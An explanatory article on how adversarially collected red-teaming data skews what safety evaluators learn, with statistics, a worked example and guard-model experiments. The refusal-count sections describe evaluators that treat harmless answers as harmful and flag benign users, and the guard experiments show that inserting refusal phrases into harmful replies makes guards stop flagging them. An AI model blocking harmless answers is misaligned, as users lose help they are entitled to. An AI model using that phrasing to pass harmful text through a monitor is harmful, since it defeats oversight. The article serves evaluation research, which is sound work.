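# Selection effects when adversarially collected data trains safety evaluators

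## What safety evaluators are and how their training data is gathered

A safety evaluator is a system that labels or scores text for harm. The text may be a user's prompt to an AI system, the system's reply, or a whole conversation. Companies that run chatbots use evaluators to block dangerous exchanges and to test and train new models. An evaluator is usually a language model, or a classifier built from one, and it learns to recognise harm from examples that people or other models have labelled.

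Many of the examples used to train safety evaluators come from red teaming, in which people try to make a model do harm, either by hand or with programs. The resulting prompts and conversations are called red-teaming data. A selection effect arises when the way examples are collected makes the dataset differ from the population the evaluator will later judge.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A guard model screens prompts or replies while a system is in use, and its input varies by product. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard from the company Astroware AI that classifies only the user's prompt, before the assistant replies. The operator can then block the request, log it, or send it for review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts its guard later in the exchange. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the previous generation of such systems examined replies in isolation,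 while the newer one scores each reply together with the conversation around it. A classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

Some guards check conversations after they have taken place. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for teams that review logged conversations. It takes the user's request, optionally with the reply, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. The team decides how high a score must be before a person looks at the conversation.

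A judge is a language model that rates another model's replies, usually in a test. The tester runs a set of attacks, has the judge label each reply, and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that lead to a reply the judge labels harmful. Judges also produce training labels, so one evaluator's labels can serve as ground truth for another. For Iris, a jury of language models labelled 60,361 records. On a sample that people had also labelled, the jury matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies.

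A preference model learns from human choices between two replies to the same prompt. It assigns each reply a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit this rule, where *a* and *b* are the scores of replies A and B:

P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. A model trained on comparisons alone can therefore rank replies but has no fixed score at which harm begins. Developers use the score as a reward during reinforcement learning, which shifts the assistant towards replies that score well. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) set the boundary between safe and unsafe replies at zero. It trained one model to score helpfulness and a second, the cost model, to score harm, both from the prompt and the reply. Crowdworkers ranked the replies in each pair and also marked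 each one safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories. An extra term in the training objective pushed the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

### Counting errors

Suppose an evaluator examines 1,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

- The base rate is the share of truly harmful cases in the population: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
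- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the evaluator flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

Here a third of the flags are wrong, although the false positive rate is 5%. That fraction grows as the base rate falls, even if the evaluator stays the same. The makers of a test set largely choose its base rate. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues, 57% of the prompts are unsafe.

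An evaluator that produces a continuous score also needs a threshold for flagging content. Ovalle and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which Iris flagged no more than 5% of the safe items in their test set. At that threshold, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies. They advise teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, since false positive rates in production may differ.

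### One red-teaming conversation, from instruction to label

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents an early case in unusual detail. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant. It instructed them to "make the AI behave badly" and to get it to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things.

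The worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack, then typed an opening message. The interface showed two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Because a language model's replies vary at random, showing two per turn gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. Each choice also produced a labelled pair for training a preference model, even when neither reply was harmful. Ganguli and colleagues let the worker decide what counted as "harmful".

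Workers were asked for four turns but not held to that number, and most conversations had one to four. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). A task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics, and workers could take on another task after finishing one.

The researchers collected 38,961 attacks in this way. Of these data, they used only the choices workers made while attacking one particular assistant to train their preference model, so they gathered far more attacks on that assistant (17,739) than on any other. Because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, they also collected comparisons about helpfulness through a separate interface and trained the preference model to predict both helpfulness and harmlessness.

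They then used the scores for rejection sampling, in which the assistant wrote 16 replies and the worker saw only the two that scored as least harmful. They also used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Where selection enters

Selection occurs in this procedure whenever someone decides who takes part, what they should try, which attempts to keep, which model replies, and who labels the result. Ganguli and colleagues reported enough detail to trace all of these decisions.

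Their red team consisted of 324 people in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from the freelance platform Upwork. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them reused a template in which they asked for an insulting term for some group that starts with a given letter, then changed the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific or especially skilled attackers had driven their main results, which compared the safety of different assistants, and found that they had not. This finding supports the comparison but is weaker evidence about what a classifier would learn from the text, since the repeated templates remain in the data.

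The instructions called for creativity, a single topic per attack and no obvious profanity, and they encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. They gave workers no reason to ask innocent questions about dangerous subjects. Workers also never tried some kinds of attack. None asked for a malicious program, although the assistants' training data included Python code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got harmful output by asking an assistant to play a malevolent character, but the released dataset contains no attacks of this kind.

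Ganguli and colleagues kept failed attacks along with successful ones. Workers reported success about 35% of the time, and their ratings clustered at 0 and 4. The public release leaves out material that a filter for personal information caught. Other projects select more heavily at this stage. From their second round of training onwards, Dai and colleagues studied successful attacks and added prompts that exposed weaknesses not covered by their original set. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the safety of companion chatbots, began with 43,851 conversations. It kept only the 8,666 that at least two language models had flagged as unsafe, which excluded any harmful conversations those models missed. After more screening and cleaning, 2,123 remained for a person to label.

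The choice of replying model matters because it determines what there is to label. Anthropic used four types of assistant, at up to three sizes each, and assigned workers to them at random without saying which was which:

| Type of assistant | How it worked | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | a language model shown one sample conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | the same, shown 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | 21,957 |
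| Rejection sampling | the prompted model, with the preference model filtering its replies | 3,981 |
| Reinforcement learning | the prompted model, trained further to score well with the preference model | 7,871 |

The rejection-sampling assistants tended to be harmless by being evasive. However, the harm comparisons that trained the preference model all used replies from a single model, the largest prompted assistant. Dai and colleagues took replies from whichever version of their model was in training at the time, so each round of labels covered a different version.

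In Anthropic's procedure, the attacker both chose between the replies and graded the attack. To see whether others would agree with the grades, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. With the attacker counted as a fourth rater, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, it reached 0.55. These figures are low for labels that others might treat as fact, but they cover only the success ratings. Nobody re-judged the choices between replies in that exercise.

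### Data from other sources

Developers can also sample real use, have a model write the examples, or merge existing datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024, most of them meant for testing models. About half were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few contained natural conversations between users and language models.

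WildChat is the usual source of such conversations. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that it contains 3.2 million conversations with real users. For the harmless part of TRACE, Wu and colleagues took the WildChat prompts that the dataset's creators had labelled safe, divided them into English and Chinese, and drew 1% of each group at random. The sample is therefore random only among prompts already labelled safe. Iris's training data combined WildChat with several public safety datasets.

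Logs of real conversations may not reflect ordinary use. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another popular source, holds a million conversations from two public websites where people tried out chatbots in 2023. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts cluster towards the start. Researchers may then select again and decide the mix of prompts themselves. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, drew on both collections but used an automatic moderation tool's labels to balance harmful and benign prompts.

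Synthetic data starts from a written description of what the evaluator should catch. HaloGuard's developers wrote 46 policies, some covering harmful requests and others harmless ones, divided them into 2,940 subcategories, and used these to generate about 1.26 million prompt records. Nobody recruits attackers, so the policies and the generating model determine what the data contains. The developers acknowledge that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style, unlike what users type. They tried to counter this by modelling their prompts on the style of real text.

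Developers now routinely merge safety datasets. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes the largest case. Mistral, a French AI company, trained this guard model on about 54.1 million samples, 45.2 million of which came from public text datasets. (A sample is a text paired with a yes-or-no question about it, so the same text can occur many times.) The datasets used different categories and definitions of a violation, so Mistral wrote a separate conversion procedure for each one and attached an instruction on how strict to be. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), these instructions ranged from strict for adversarial jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) to lenient for data about the quality of replies. Mistral also dropped samples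 whose labels conflicted with another language model's output.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 32,460 samples from nine public datasets and relabelled all of them. Three language models labelled each sample. When all three agreed on both the verdict and the category of harm, the researchers kept that label, which settled 20,133 samples. People decided the other 12,327. Relabelling on this scale can correct many wrong labels, but it cannot add a kind of conversation that none of the nine datasets contained.

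## How selection changes what a classifier learns

If a training set contains many harmful answers to questions about poisons and hardly any harmless ones, a classifier trained on it will learn that an answer about poisons is probably harmful, even if every label is correct. The size of this error depends on how much more likely harmful answers about poisons were to be collected than harmless ones.

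### The odds formula

Each example has features, x, and a label, y, where y = 1 means harmful and y = 0 means harmless. The features are whatever the classifier can use, such as the words of a prompt, its format, or whether the reply refuses. An example enters the training set with selection probability s(x, y), which may depend on both its features and its label.

Among examples with features x, the number of harmful ones that enter the set is proportional to s(x, 1) × P(y = 1 | x), and the number of harmless ones to s(x, 0) × P(y = 0 | x). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm, meaning the number of harmful examples for each harmless one:

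odds of harm given x, in the set = [s(x, 1) / s(x, 0)] × odds of harm given x, in the population

If harmful answers about poisons were ten times as likely to enter the set as harmless ones, a true risk of 1% would look like a risk of about 9%.

Statisticians usually take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into an addition. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, write the result as g(x) = f(x) + b(x), where f is the log-odds in the population, g is the log-odds in the set, and b is the logarithm of the selection ratio. The formula needs selection probabilities above zero, which *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) includes in its definition of sample selection. If no harmless example with features x can enter the set, every example in the set with those features is harmful, and the data give no information about the true odds for x.

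### Selection on the label alone

When selection depends only on the label, the ratio is the same for every x, so selection adds a constant, b, to the log-odds. Logistic regression models the log-odds as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features, so adding b changes the intercept but not the weights. Subtracting b from the intercept of a model fitted to the skewed set recovers the population's odds.

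Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease (the cases) with people who do not (the controls), often in equal numbers. For a rare disease, this is much cheaper than following a random sample until enough people fall ill. Researchers cannot tell from the study alone how common the disease is, so the intercept remains unknown without outside information, as *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information* (2024) points out.

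The formula makes no assumption about the shape of f, so something similar should happen in a neural network. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that training on two safe samples for every unsafe one, instead of equal numbers, made the guard more permissive. Some borderline test samples moved from unsafe to safe. Under the formula, this change in the mix halves the odds of harm, so the samples that move should be those whose earlier probability of harm was between a half and two thirds. The Qwen team used this effect by training models on different mixes and labelling the samples on which the models disagreed "controversial".

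Changing the proportion of cases in the sample leaves the slopes unchanged only if the model has the right form. Fithian and Hastie give a fictitious example in which 10% of people have a family history of a rare disease and half the population eats oatmeal. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the model has only one slope for oatmeal. That slope is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, so oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about four. It is −0.83 when the model is fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, so oatmeal appears to protect against the disease. The single slope is a compromise between the effects in the two groups, and people without a family history influence it much more once the sampling has raised their apparent risk.

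### Selection on the features alone

Suppose a team collects conversations about weapons at ten times the rate of other conversations, and labels and keeps all of them. Then s(x, 1) equals s(x, 0) for every x, so the odds of harm given x are the same in the set as in the population. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) describes this situation as covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not.

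Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, argued that selection of this kind does not affect logistic regression if every sort of input has some chance of entering the training set. In a test on census records, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to be included. As the training set grew, logistic regression came to perform as well as it did when trained on random samples. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent given the label, got worse with more data.

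That reassurance also depends on the form of the model. A straight line fitted to a curve follows it most closely where the data are densest. Similarly, if a classifier has one weight for the word "kill", training will set that weight to fit whichever conversations dominate the training set, which might be threats in one set and questions about computer processes in another. Large language models can represent the difference between those uses, but they may still fit a region of the data badly if it holds few examples, because errors there add little to the total that training minimises.

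### Selection on both

If selection depends on both features and label, Zadrozny concludes, we "cannot hope to learn" the mapping from one to the other without further data on what governed the selection. This is slightly too pessimistic. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write the logarithm of the selection probability as

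log s(x, y) = δ₀ + δ₁x + δ₂y + δ₃xy

and prove that selection changes the slope of x in a logistic model by exactly δ₃. Only this last term, the interaction, does any damage to the slope. Imagine that a sensitive subject makes selection ten times as likely, that harm makes it a hundred times as likely, and that the two factors simply multiply. Selection then depends on both features and label, yet the ratio s(x, 1) / s(x, 0) is 100 for every subject, and only the intercept moves.

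When selection depends on the combination of a feature and the label, the feature can predict the label in the collected data even if it does not in the population. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out a simple case in *Competency Problems*. Suppose a word occurs equally often under both labels, and the people building the dataset reject each example that combines the word with label 0 with probability r. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the probability of label 1 is 1 / (2 − r). With r = 0.9, about 91% of them have label 1. Collecting more data by the same process does not help, because a larger sample only estimates the wrong value more precisely.

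Selection can also weaken a real signal. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to avoid obvious profanity. Suppose profanity multiplied the odds of harm by 4 in ordinary traffic, and the instruction led red-teamers to leave out three quarters of the profane attacks they would otherwise have written. If nothing else changed, the odds ratio would fall to 1, and profanity would no longer predict harm in the training set.

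How much a suspected interaction matters depends on its size. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide to clinical research, calls the choice of control group the "Achilles heel" of case-control studies. A well-known study from the late 1970s, which illustrates the difficulty, compared 367 patients with pancreatic cancer with 643 other patients of the same doctors and found that the odds of cancer were 2.75 times as high among coffee drinkers. Some of the controls may have had illnesses that made them cut down on coffee, and later studies failed to reproduce the link, so the choice of controls seems to explain the result. But when Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, adjusted for selection under assumptions they thought plausible, the ratio fell only to 2.12. They assumed no interaction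 between coffee and cancer in the selection model, which rules out much of the possible distortion in advance. Still, finding a flaw in the sampling does not prove that the flaw explains the error.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The population consists of replies on sensitive subjects in ordinary use. A reply counts as engaging if it addresses the substance of the request, whether or not it is harmful.

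| | Population | Red-team set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engages, harmless | 96,800 | 500 |
| Engages, harmful | 200 | 3,500 |
| Refuses (harmless) | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm given engagement | 0.2% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy of the rule "engaged means unsafe" | 3.2% | 95% |

The population column gives the proportions in a far larger stream. The red-team set contains more harmful replies than the column does, so it cannot be a subset of the column's 100,000. Only the relative selection probabilities matter, because any common factor cancels.

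Among replies that engage, the odds of harm are 1 to 484 in the population and 7 to 1 in the red-team set, so the selection ratio is 7 × 484 = 3,388. Part of this ratio comes from the large number of harmful replies in the red-team set. If the set kept its 3,500 harmful replies but drew the other 6,500 at random from all harmless replies, about 6,305 of those would engage and 195 would refuse. Harm given engagement would be 36%, and the rule would be right only 37% of the time, so the training data would be strong evidence against it. The actual red-team set has only 500 harmless replies that engage, less than a twelfth as many.

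The standard case-control correction does not undo this. The share of harmful replies in both columns gives a selection ratio of about 269. Dividing the odds by that ratio would lower the estimated risk of harm given engagement from 87.5% to 2.5%, which is still twelve times the true risk. The rule's false positive rate is also unreliable. Selection on the label alone would not change it, since it is calculated only from harmless replies, but here it is 8% in the red-team set and 97% in the population.

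A classifier may learn such a rule, even though judging the content of each reply could in principle give perfect accuracy, because engagement is much easier to detect than harm. Relying on engagement leaves 500 errors in 10,000, and judging harm itself would remove only those 500. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that training can succeed by relying on a surface feature when that feature carries much more information about the label than the intent behind the text does. This condition makes better sense if it concerns information a model can easily extract, because when intent fixes the label and the labels are correct, no feature can be more informative than intent.

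### Which case fits red-teaming data

Red-teaming data is selected on both features and label, and the two kinds of selection probably interact strongly. The crowdworkers studied by Ganguli and colleagues chose the subjects and the wording, which selects on features, and they sought out harmful replies, which selects on the label. These interact because dangerous subjects entered the data mainly through attempts to provoke harm. The data might well include a harmful answer about poisons, but it would almost never include a harmless answer to a student's question about them, because nobody was paid to ask such questions.

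Developers often strengthen the selection effect when they add harmless data from a different source. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained a guard on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests that includes factual questions, creative writing and help with code. Each label therefore came from a single source, which largely determined the prompts' subject and style. The harmless test prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so the test could not show how the guard treats other kinds of harmless prompts.

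*SafeThinker* (2026) took 6,000 harmless samples from two general-purpose collections and 4,950 harmful ones from a set of attack queries, and states that this 1.2 to 1 ratio "ensures robustness against false positives". The ratio can reduce false positives caused by too many harmful examples, but it cannot make up for a shortage of harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones. *DT-Guard* (2026) balanced its 811,897 samples, 39% of them unsafe, more carefully across nine risk categories and included 44,763 borderline cases. However, these proportions alone do not show how closely the safe samples resemble the unsafe ones.

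The choice of model used to generate replies can also affect what a classifier learns. Models with safety training rarely write unsafe replies, so the Qwen team generated them with base models, which have not had that training. If base models write differently, the classifier can learn to treat their style as a sign of harm. The team also looked for false cues in the prompts, and paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not treat "make" as suspicious. In that pair, "bomb" still appears only in the unsafe prompt.

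For a trained classifier, selection depends on the label as well as the features, because the classifier works with something coarser than the full text, and exchanges that share a subject and a tone can still differ in label. Selection would depend on features alone for an ideal classifier that used the full text, if that text settled whether an exchange was harmful. The probability of harm given the text would then always be 0 or 1, and no selection ratio could change it. The text does not always settle the matter, however, since a locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question. If this is correct, evaluators that extract finer features should be less affected by selection, but they would still have to learn the right distinction from data that contains few examples of it.

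In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a classifier flagged 91–100% of harmless requests on the harmful topics when its training data included no such requests.

### Label noise, change over time and evasion

An evaluator can also fail because some of its labels are wrong. Every label in the worked example is right, so relabelling the 10,000 replies perfectly would not change the 87.5%. *How to be fair?* (2024), which studies bias against social groups in classifiers, models wrong labels and selection bias separately. In its model, selection bias leaves the labels unchanged and changes each group's odds by that group's own selection ratio.

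Wrong labels and gaps in the data also need different remedies. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for wrong labels in the data for its content filter. They split the training set in two, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. Auditors checked a random portion of the examples where the model disagreed with the label, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, annotators relabelled everything the models had flagged. This can find careless labelling, but not a gap that both halves share. Without the human check, it could even do harm. In the worked example, a model that had learned "engaged means unsafe" would flag the 500 harmless replies that engage as mislabelled, although their labels are correct and these replies are the only evidence against the rule.

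Selection causes errors from the first day, whereas the mismatch caused by change over time may be absent at first and grows as users, products and attacks change. Testing the evaluator on a random sample from the month when the training data was collected would help to separate the two, because later changes cannot explain failures on that sample. Markov and colleagues responded to change by adjusting their sampling as traffic shifted, but this does not help with a category of text that the sampling never reaches.

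In evasion, an attacker alters a text to get it past the evaluator, which usually leads to a miss. Where harmless examples are scarce, selection mostly causes false alarms, which affect people who are not trying to fool anyone. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input to override its task), tests separately for evasion, false alarms and distribution shift. Separate tests matter because a fix for one problem can worsen another. For example, if a developer adds thousands of attacks with deliberate misspellings to the training set but no harmless text with misspellings, the evaluator may get better at catching such attacks but also start to flag people who spell badly.

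### The case for oversampling attacks

The usual argument for filling a training set with attacks is that harm is rare, random sampling wastes labels, and missing harmful content is worse than raising a false alarm.

OpenAI's data support the premise that harmful content is rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about four of the first kind and two of the second. These rates describe the population of prompts, so they don't depend on how anyone selects the training data.

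Many labels spent on harmless examples are wasted, but not all. In the worked example, annotators would have to label about 1.75 million randomly sampled replies to find 3,500 harmful ones. Fithian and Hastie agree that many harmless examples are redundant when they outnumber harmful ones by a thousand or a million to one, but say that a harmless example resembling the harmful ones is often more useful than an obviously harmless one. Their method first fits a rough model, then keeps each example with a probability equal to that model's error on it. A harmless example that the rough model gives a 90% probability of being harmful has a 90% chance of being kept, while an obviously harmless one has almost no chance.

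That method selects on features and label together, with a strong interaction, but it works because Fithian and Hastie know every selection probability and can correct for it. If the model has the right form and the rough model is a good one, the variance of the estimates is only twice what the full data would give. Red teaming, by contrast, tends to leave out most of the harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and nobody records the selection probabilities. So it is reasonable to label fewer recipes and weather reports, but not fewer harmless answers about poisons. Medical researchers recognize a similar mistake. According to *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, a central reason tests do worse in real screening than in development is that development compares healthy controls with cancers that are often advanced.

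The premise that misses are worse than false alarms may also be true, but it bears on where to set the threshold. In the worked example's population, flagging every reply that engages produces 484 false alarms for each harmful reply caught, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 484 times as bad as a false alarm. On the odds in the red-team set, it would seem worthwhile even if a false alarm were six times as bad as a miss. A team that fears misses can choose how far to lower its threshold. If it relies on skewed data instead, it gets an adjustment that nobody chose and that varies in size from one feature to another.

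Rarity and cost together are a good reason to look for harmful examples, but they do not require selecting on the label. OpenAI scored a large random sample of its production traffic with its current model. It then had annotators label some samples chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This was close to selection on features, because the score depends only on the text and the labels came afterwards. The method found up to 22 times as many undesired samples as random selection.

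With this approach, harm that the current model scores as safe enters the training set only through the random channel. Attacks that no user has tried do not enter at all, so developers still need red teams to supply them. The approach also did not prevent every false cue. Markov and colleagues report that an unbalanced training set could lead their model to overgeneralise to anything of the form "X is hateful". They used human red-teaming to help find such patterns, then added synthetic or hand-picked examples to correct them.

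## When answering at all is read as harm

Suppose a user asks how a poison acts on the body. An assistant can explain this without saying how to make or use the poison, or it can decline. Neither reply does harm. The engagement claim is that a safety evaluator trained on red-teaming data will still give the explanation the higher harm score. For a prompt *p*, a harmless answer *a* and a harmless refusal *r*:

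harm score(*p*, *a*) > harm score(*p*, *r*)

An evaluator can treat answering as harm in two ways. It may score a reply too favourably for refusing, or it may penalise a reply for answering. The two are equivalent in a preference model, because only the difference between two scores has meaning. In a guard model with a threshold, they cause different errors. A guard that gives too much credit for refusing will miss harmful replies that contain a polite "I cannot", while one that penalises answering will block harmless answers.

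The claim has three premises: most harmless replies in red-teaming data are refusals, harmless answers to the same kinds of prompt are scarce, and evaluators rely on whether a reply is a refusal instead of judging its content. Anyone with suitable labels can check the first two by counting, but testing the third requires experiments.

### Counting refusals

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted refusals among replies to harmful prompts in two datasets that developers use to train guards. One is WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other is GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner family of guards. Both datasets label each reply separately for harm and for refusal.

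| Reply to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |

Refusals make up 82% of the harmless replies in WildGuardMix and 87% in GR-Train, which supports the first premise for these two datasets. Harmless compliant replies make up 11% and 7% of all the replies counted. A classifier that flagged every compliant reply, whatever its content, would be right 89% of the time on WildGuardMix and 93% on GR-Train.

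The share of engaging replies that are harmful depends on how many harmless prompts a dataset includes. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuardMix, the dataset described in *WildGuard*, by having language models write both refusals and compliances and keeping a matched pair for each of 17,821 prompts. Of these prompts, 7,270 were harmless, and many of those resembled unsafe requests or asked innocently about sensitive subjects. If nearly all the compliances with the harmless prompts are harmless too, the full dataset has about 9,600 harmless replies that engage and 8,300 harmful ones. In that case, including the harmless prompts lowers the harmful share of engaging replies from 78% to about 47%.

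So treating every reply that engages with its prompt as harmful works poorly across WildGuardMix, but treating replies that engage with harmful prompts as harmful still works well. The second rule fails on only the 2,294 harmless compliances in the table, about 6% of all replies in the dataset. A classifier can do well by checking whether the prompt looks dangerous and whether the reply complies, without examining what the reply says. This suggests a narrower engagement claim, that answering counts as harm only when the prompt looks dangerous.

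One of Rao and colleagues' tests fits the narrow version. Most older guards classify harm but not refusal, so they treated every reply that a guard classified as safe as a refusal and every other reply as a compliance. This worked fairly well for Meta's Llama Guard 2 on harmful prompts, with an F1 score of 85 out of 100 at detecting refusals. (F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found.) Over all prompts, the score was only 64. A reply to "How to kill a Python process?" is harmless whether it helps or refuses, so Rao and colleagues labelled harm and refusal separately.

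The table's zero for harmful refusals is close to guaranteed by definition, because the definitions that Rao and colleagues gave their annotators count a reply that refuses and then complies as compliance. Feng and colleagues counted labels, not phrases, so a harmful reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but" could be counted as harmful compliance. The training labels also came from GPT-4, which agreed with human annotators on 95% of refusal labels but only 82% of labels for harm in replies. If GPT-4 labeled refusals harmless too readily, the table overstates how reliably refusals are harmless.

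BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, two other common sources of training data, seem to have no published counts of this kind. BeaverTails labels more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs for harm but not for refusal, so someone would have to add refusal labels first. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies, which Feng and colleagues report go beyond plain refusals by offering other help, explaining the danger or changing the subject. All of these strategies still decline the original request, so they vary the wording of safe replies more than they supply safe answers.

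Sometimes developers write the rule into the labels. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which presents a set of preference models, made comparisons from WildGuardMix by marking refusal as the better reply to a harmful prompt and compliance as the better reply to a harmless one. Feng and colleagues found that about a fifth of the compliances with harmful prompts are harmless, but this procedure still marks them as worse. The developers kept only the adversarial prompts, where the share may differ. A model trained on such labels will not measure harm, though the labels may reflect a reasonable view of how an assistant should behave.

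### Refusal sentences and guard models

To test whether guards use the cue, Feng and colleagues took replies that people had labelled harmful and inserted a refusal, such as "I cannot fulfill your request." They changed nothing else, so the harmful content remained. As controls, they inserted sentences that were not refusals, such as "The capital of France is Paris." They tried three refusals and three controls on each reply, and counted a failure if any of the three changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

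The results below are for sentences placed at the start of the reply. All figures are percentages of the same 282 harmful replies.

| Guard | Caught before the change | Lost after a refusal | Lost after a control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
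| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, stopped flagging more than half of the harmful replies it had caught once refusal wording was inserted. The effect grew as the inserted words came closer to a full refusal. "Fulfill your request" changed no verdicts, "I cannot" changed 4.6%, and "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" changed 37.7%. The refusal did not have to come first. On a second test set, WildGuard stopped flagging 59% of harmful replies when one of the refusals came at the very end.

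Feng and colleagues checked whether the guards had mistaken the altered replies for real refusals, using the five guards that also label whether a reply refuses. WildGuard relabelled the reply as a refusal in 62% of the cases where its harm verdict changed, and Qwen3Guard 8B did so in 19%. Refusal wording can evidently lower the harm score even when the guard still classifies the reply as compliance.

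This is direct evidence for half of the engagement claim. All the content was harmful, so the experiment did not test whether answering raises the score of a harmless reply.

The link to training data is an inference. The two Nemotron guards, which were trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it, reacted barely more to refusals than to the controls, while the guards trained on the two audited datasets reacted most. We would expect this order if the lopsided data were the cause, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. Size matters too, as the small Llama Guard 3 lost nearly three times as many replies as the large one. The developers of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have not disclosed the mix of their training data, so those guards cannot help determine whether the data is the cause.

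Feng and colleagues also identified parts of seven guards that seemed responsible for the effect and switched them off. Average losses on the first test fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no change in the average F1 score for harm. Some of that improvement probably came from the guards becoming more likely to flag any reply, which makes them less likely to drop a correct verdict of harm even if they still rely on the cue. The published scores imply that false alarms among 1,406 harmless replies rose from 29 to 47 for WildGuard and from 79 to 168 for the small Llama Guard 3.

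### Apologies and judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested judges in a similar way. They collected 4,606 replies to 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy that opened with an apology and a refusal, and asked 11 language models which was safer. The rest of the text was identical, so the right answer was a tie. They measured bias as the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the apologetic copy minus the percentage in which it chose the original.

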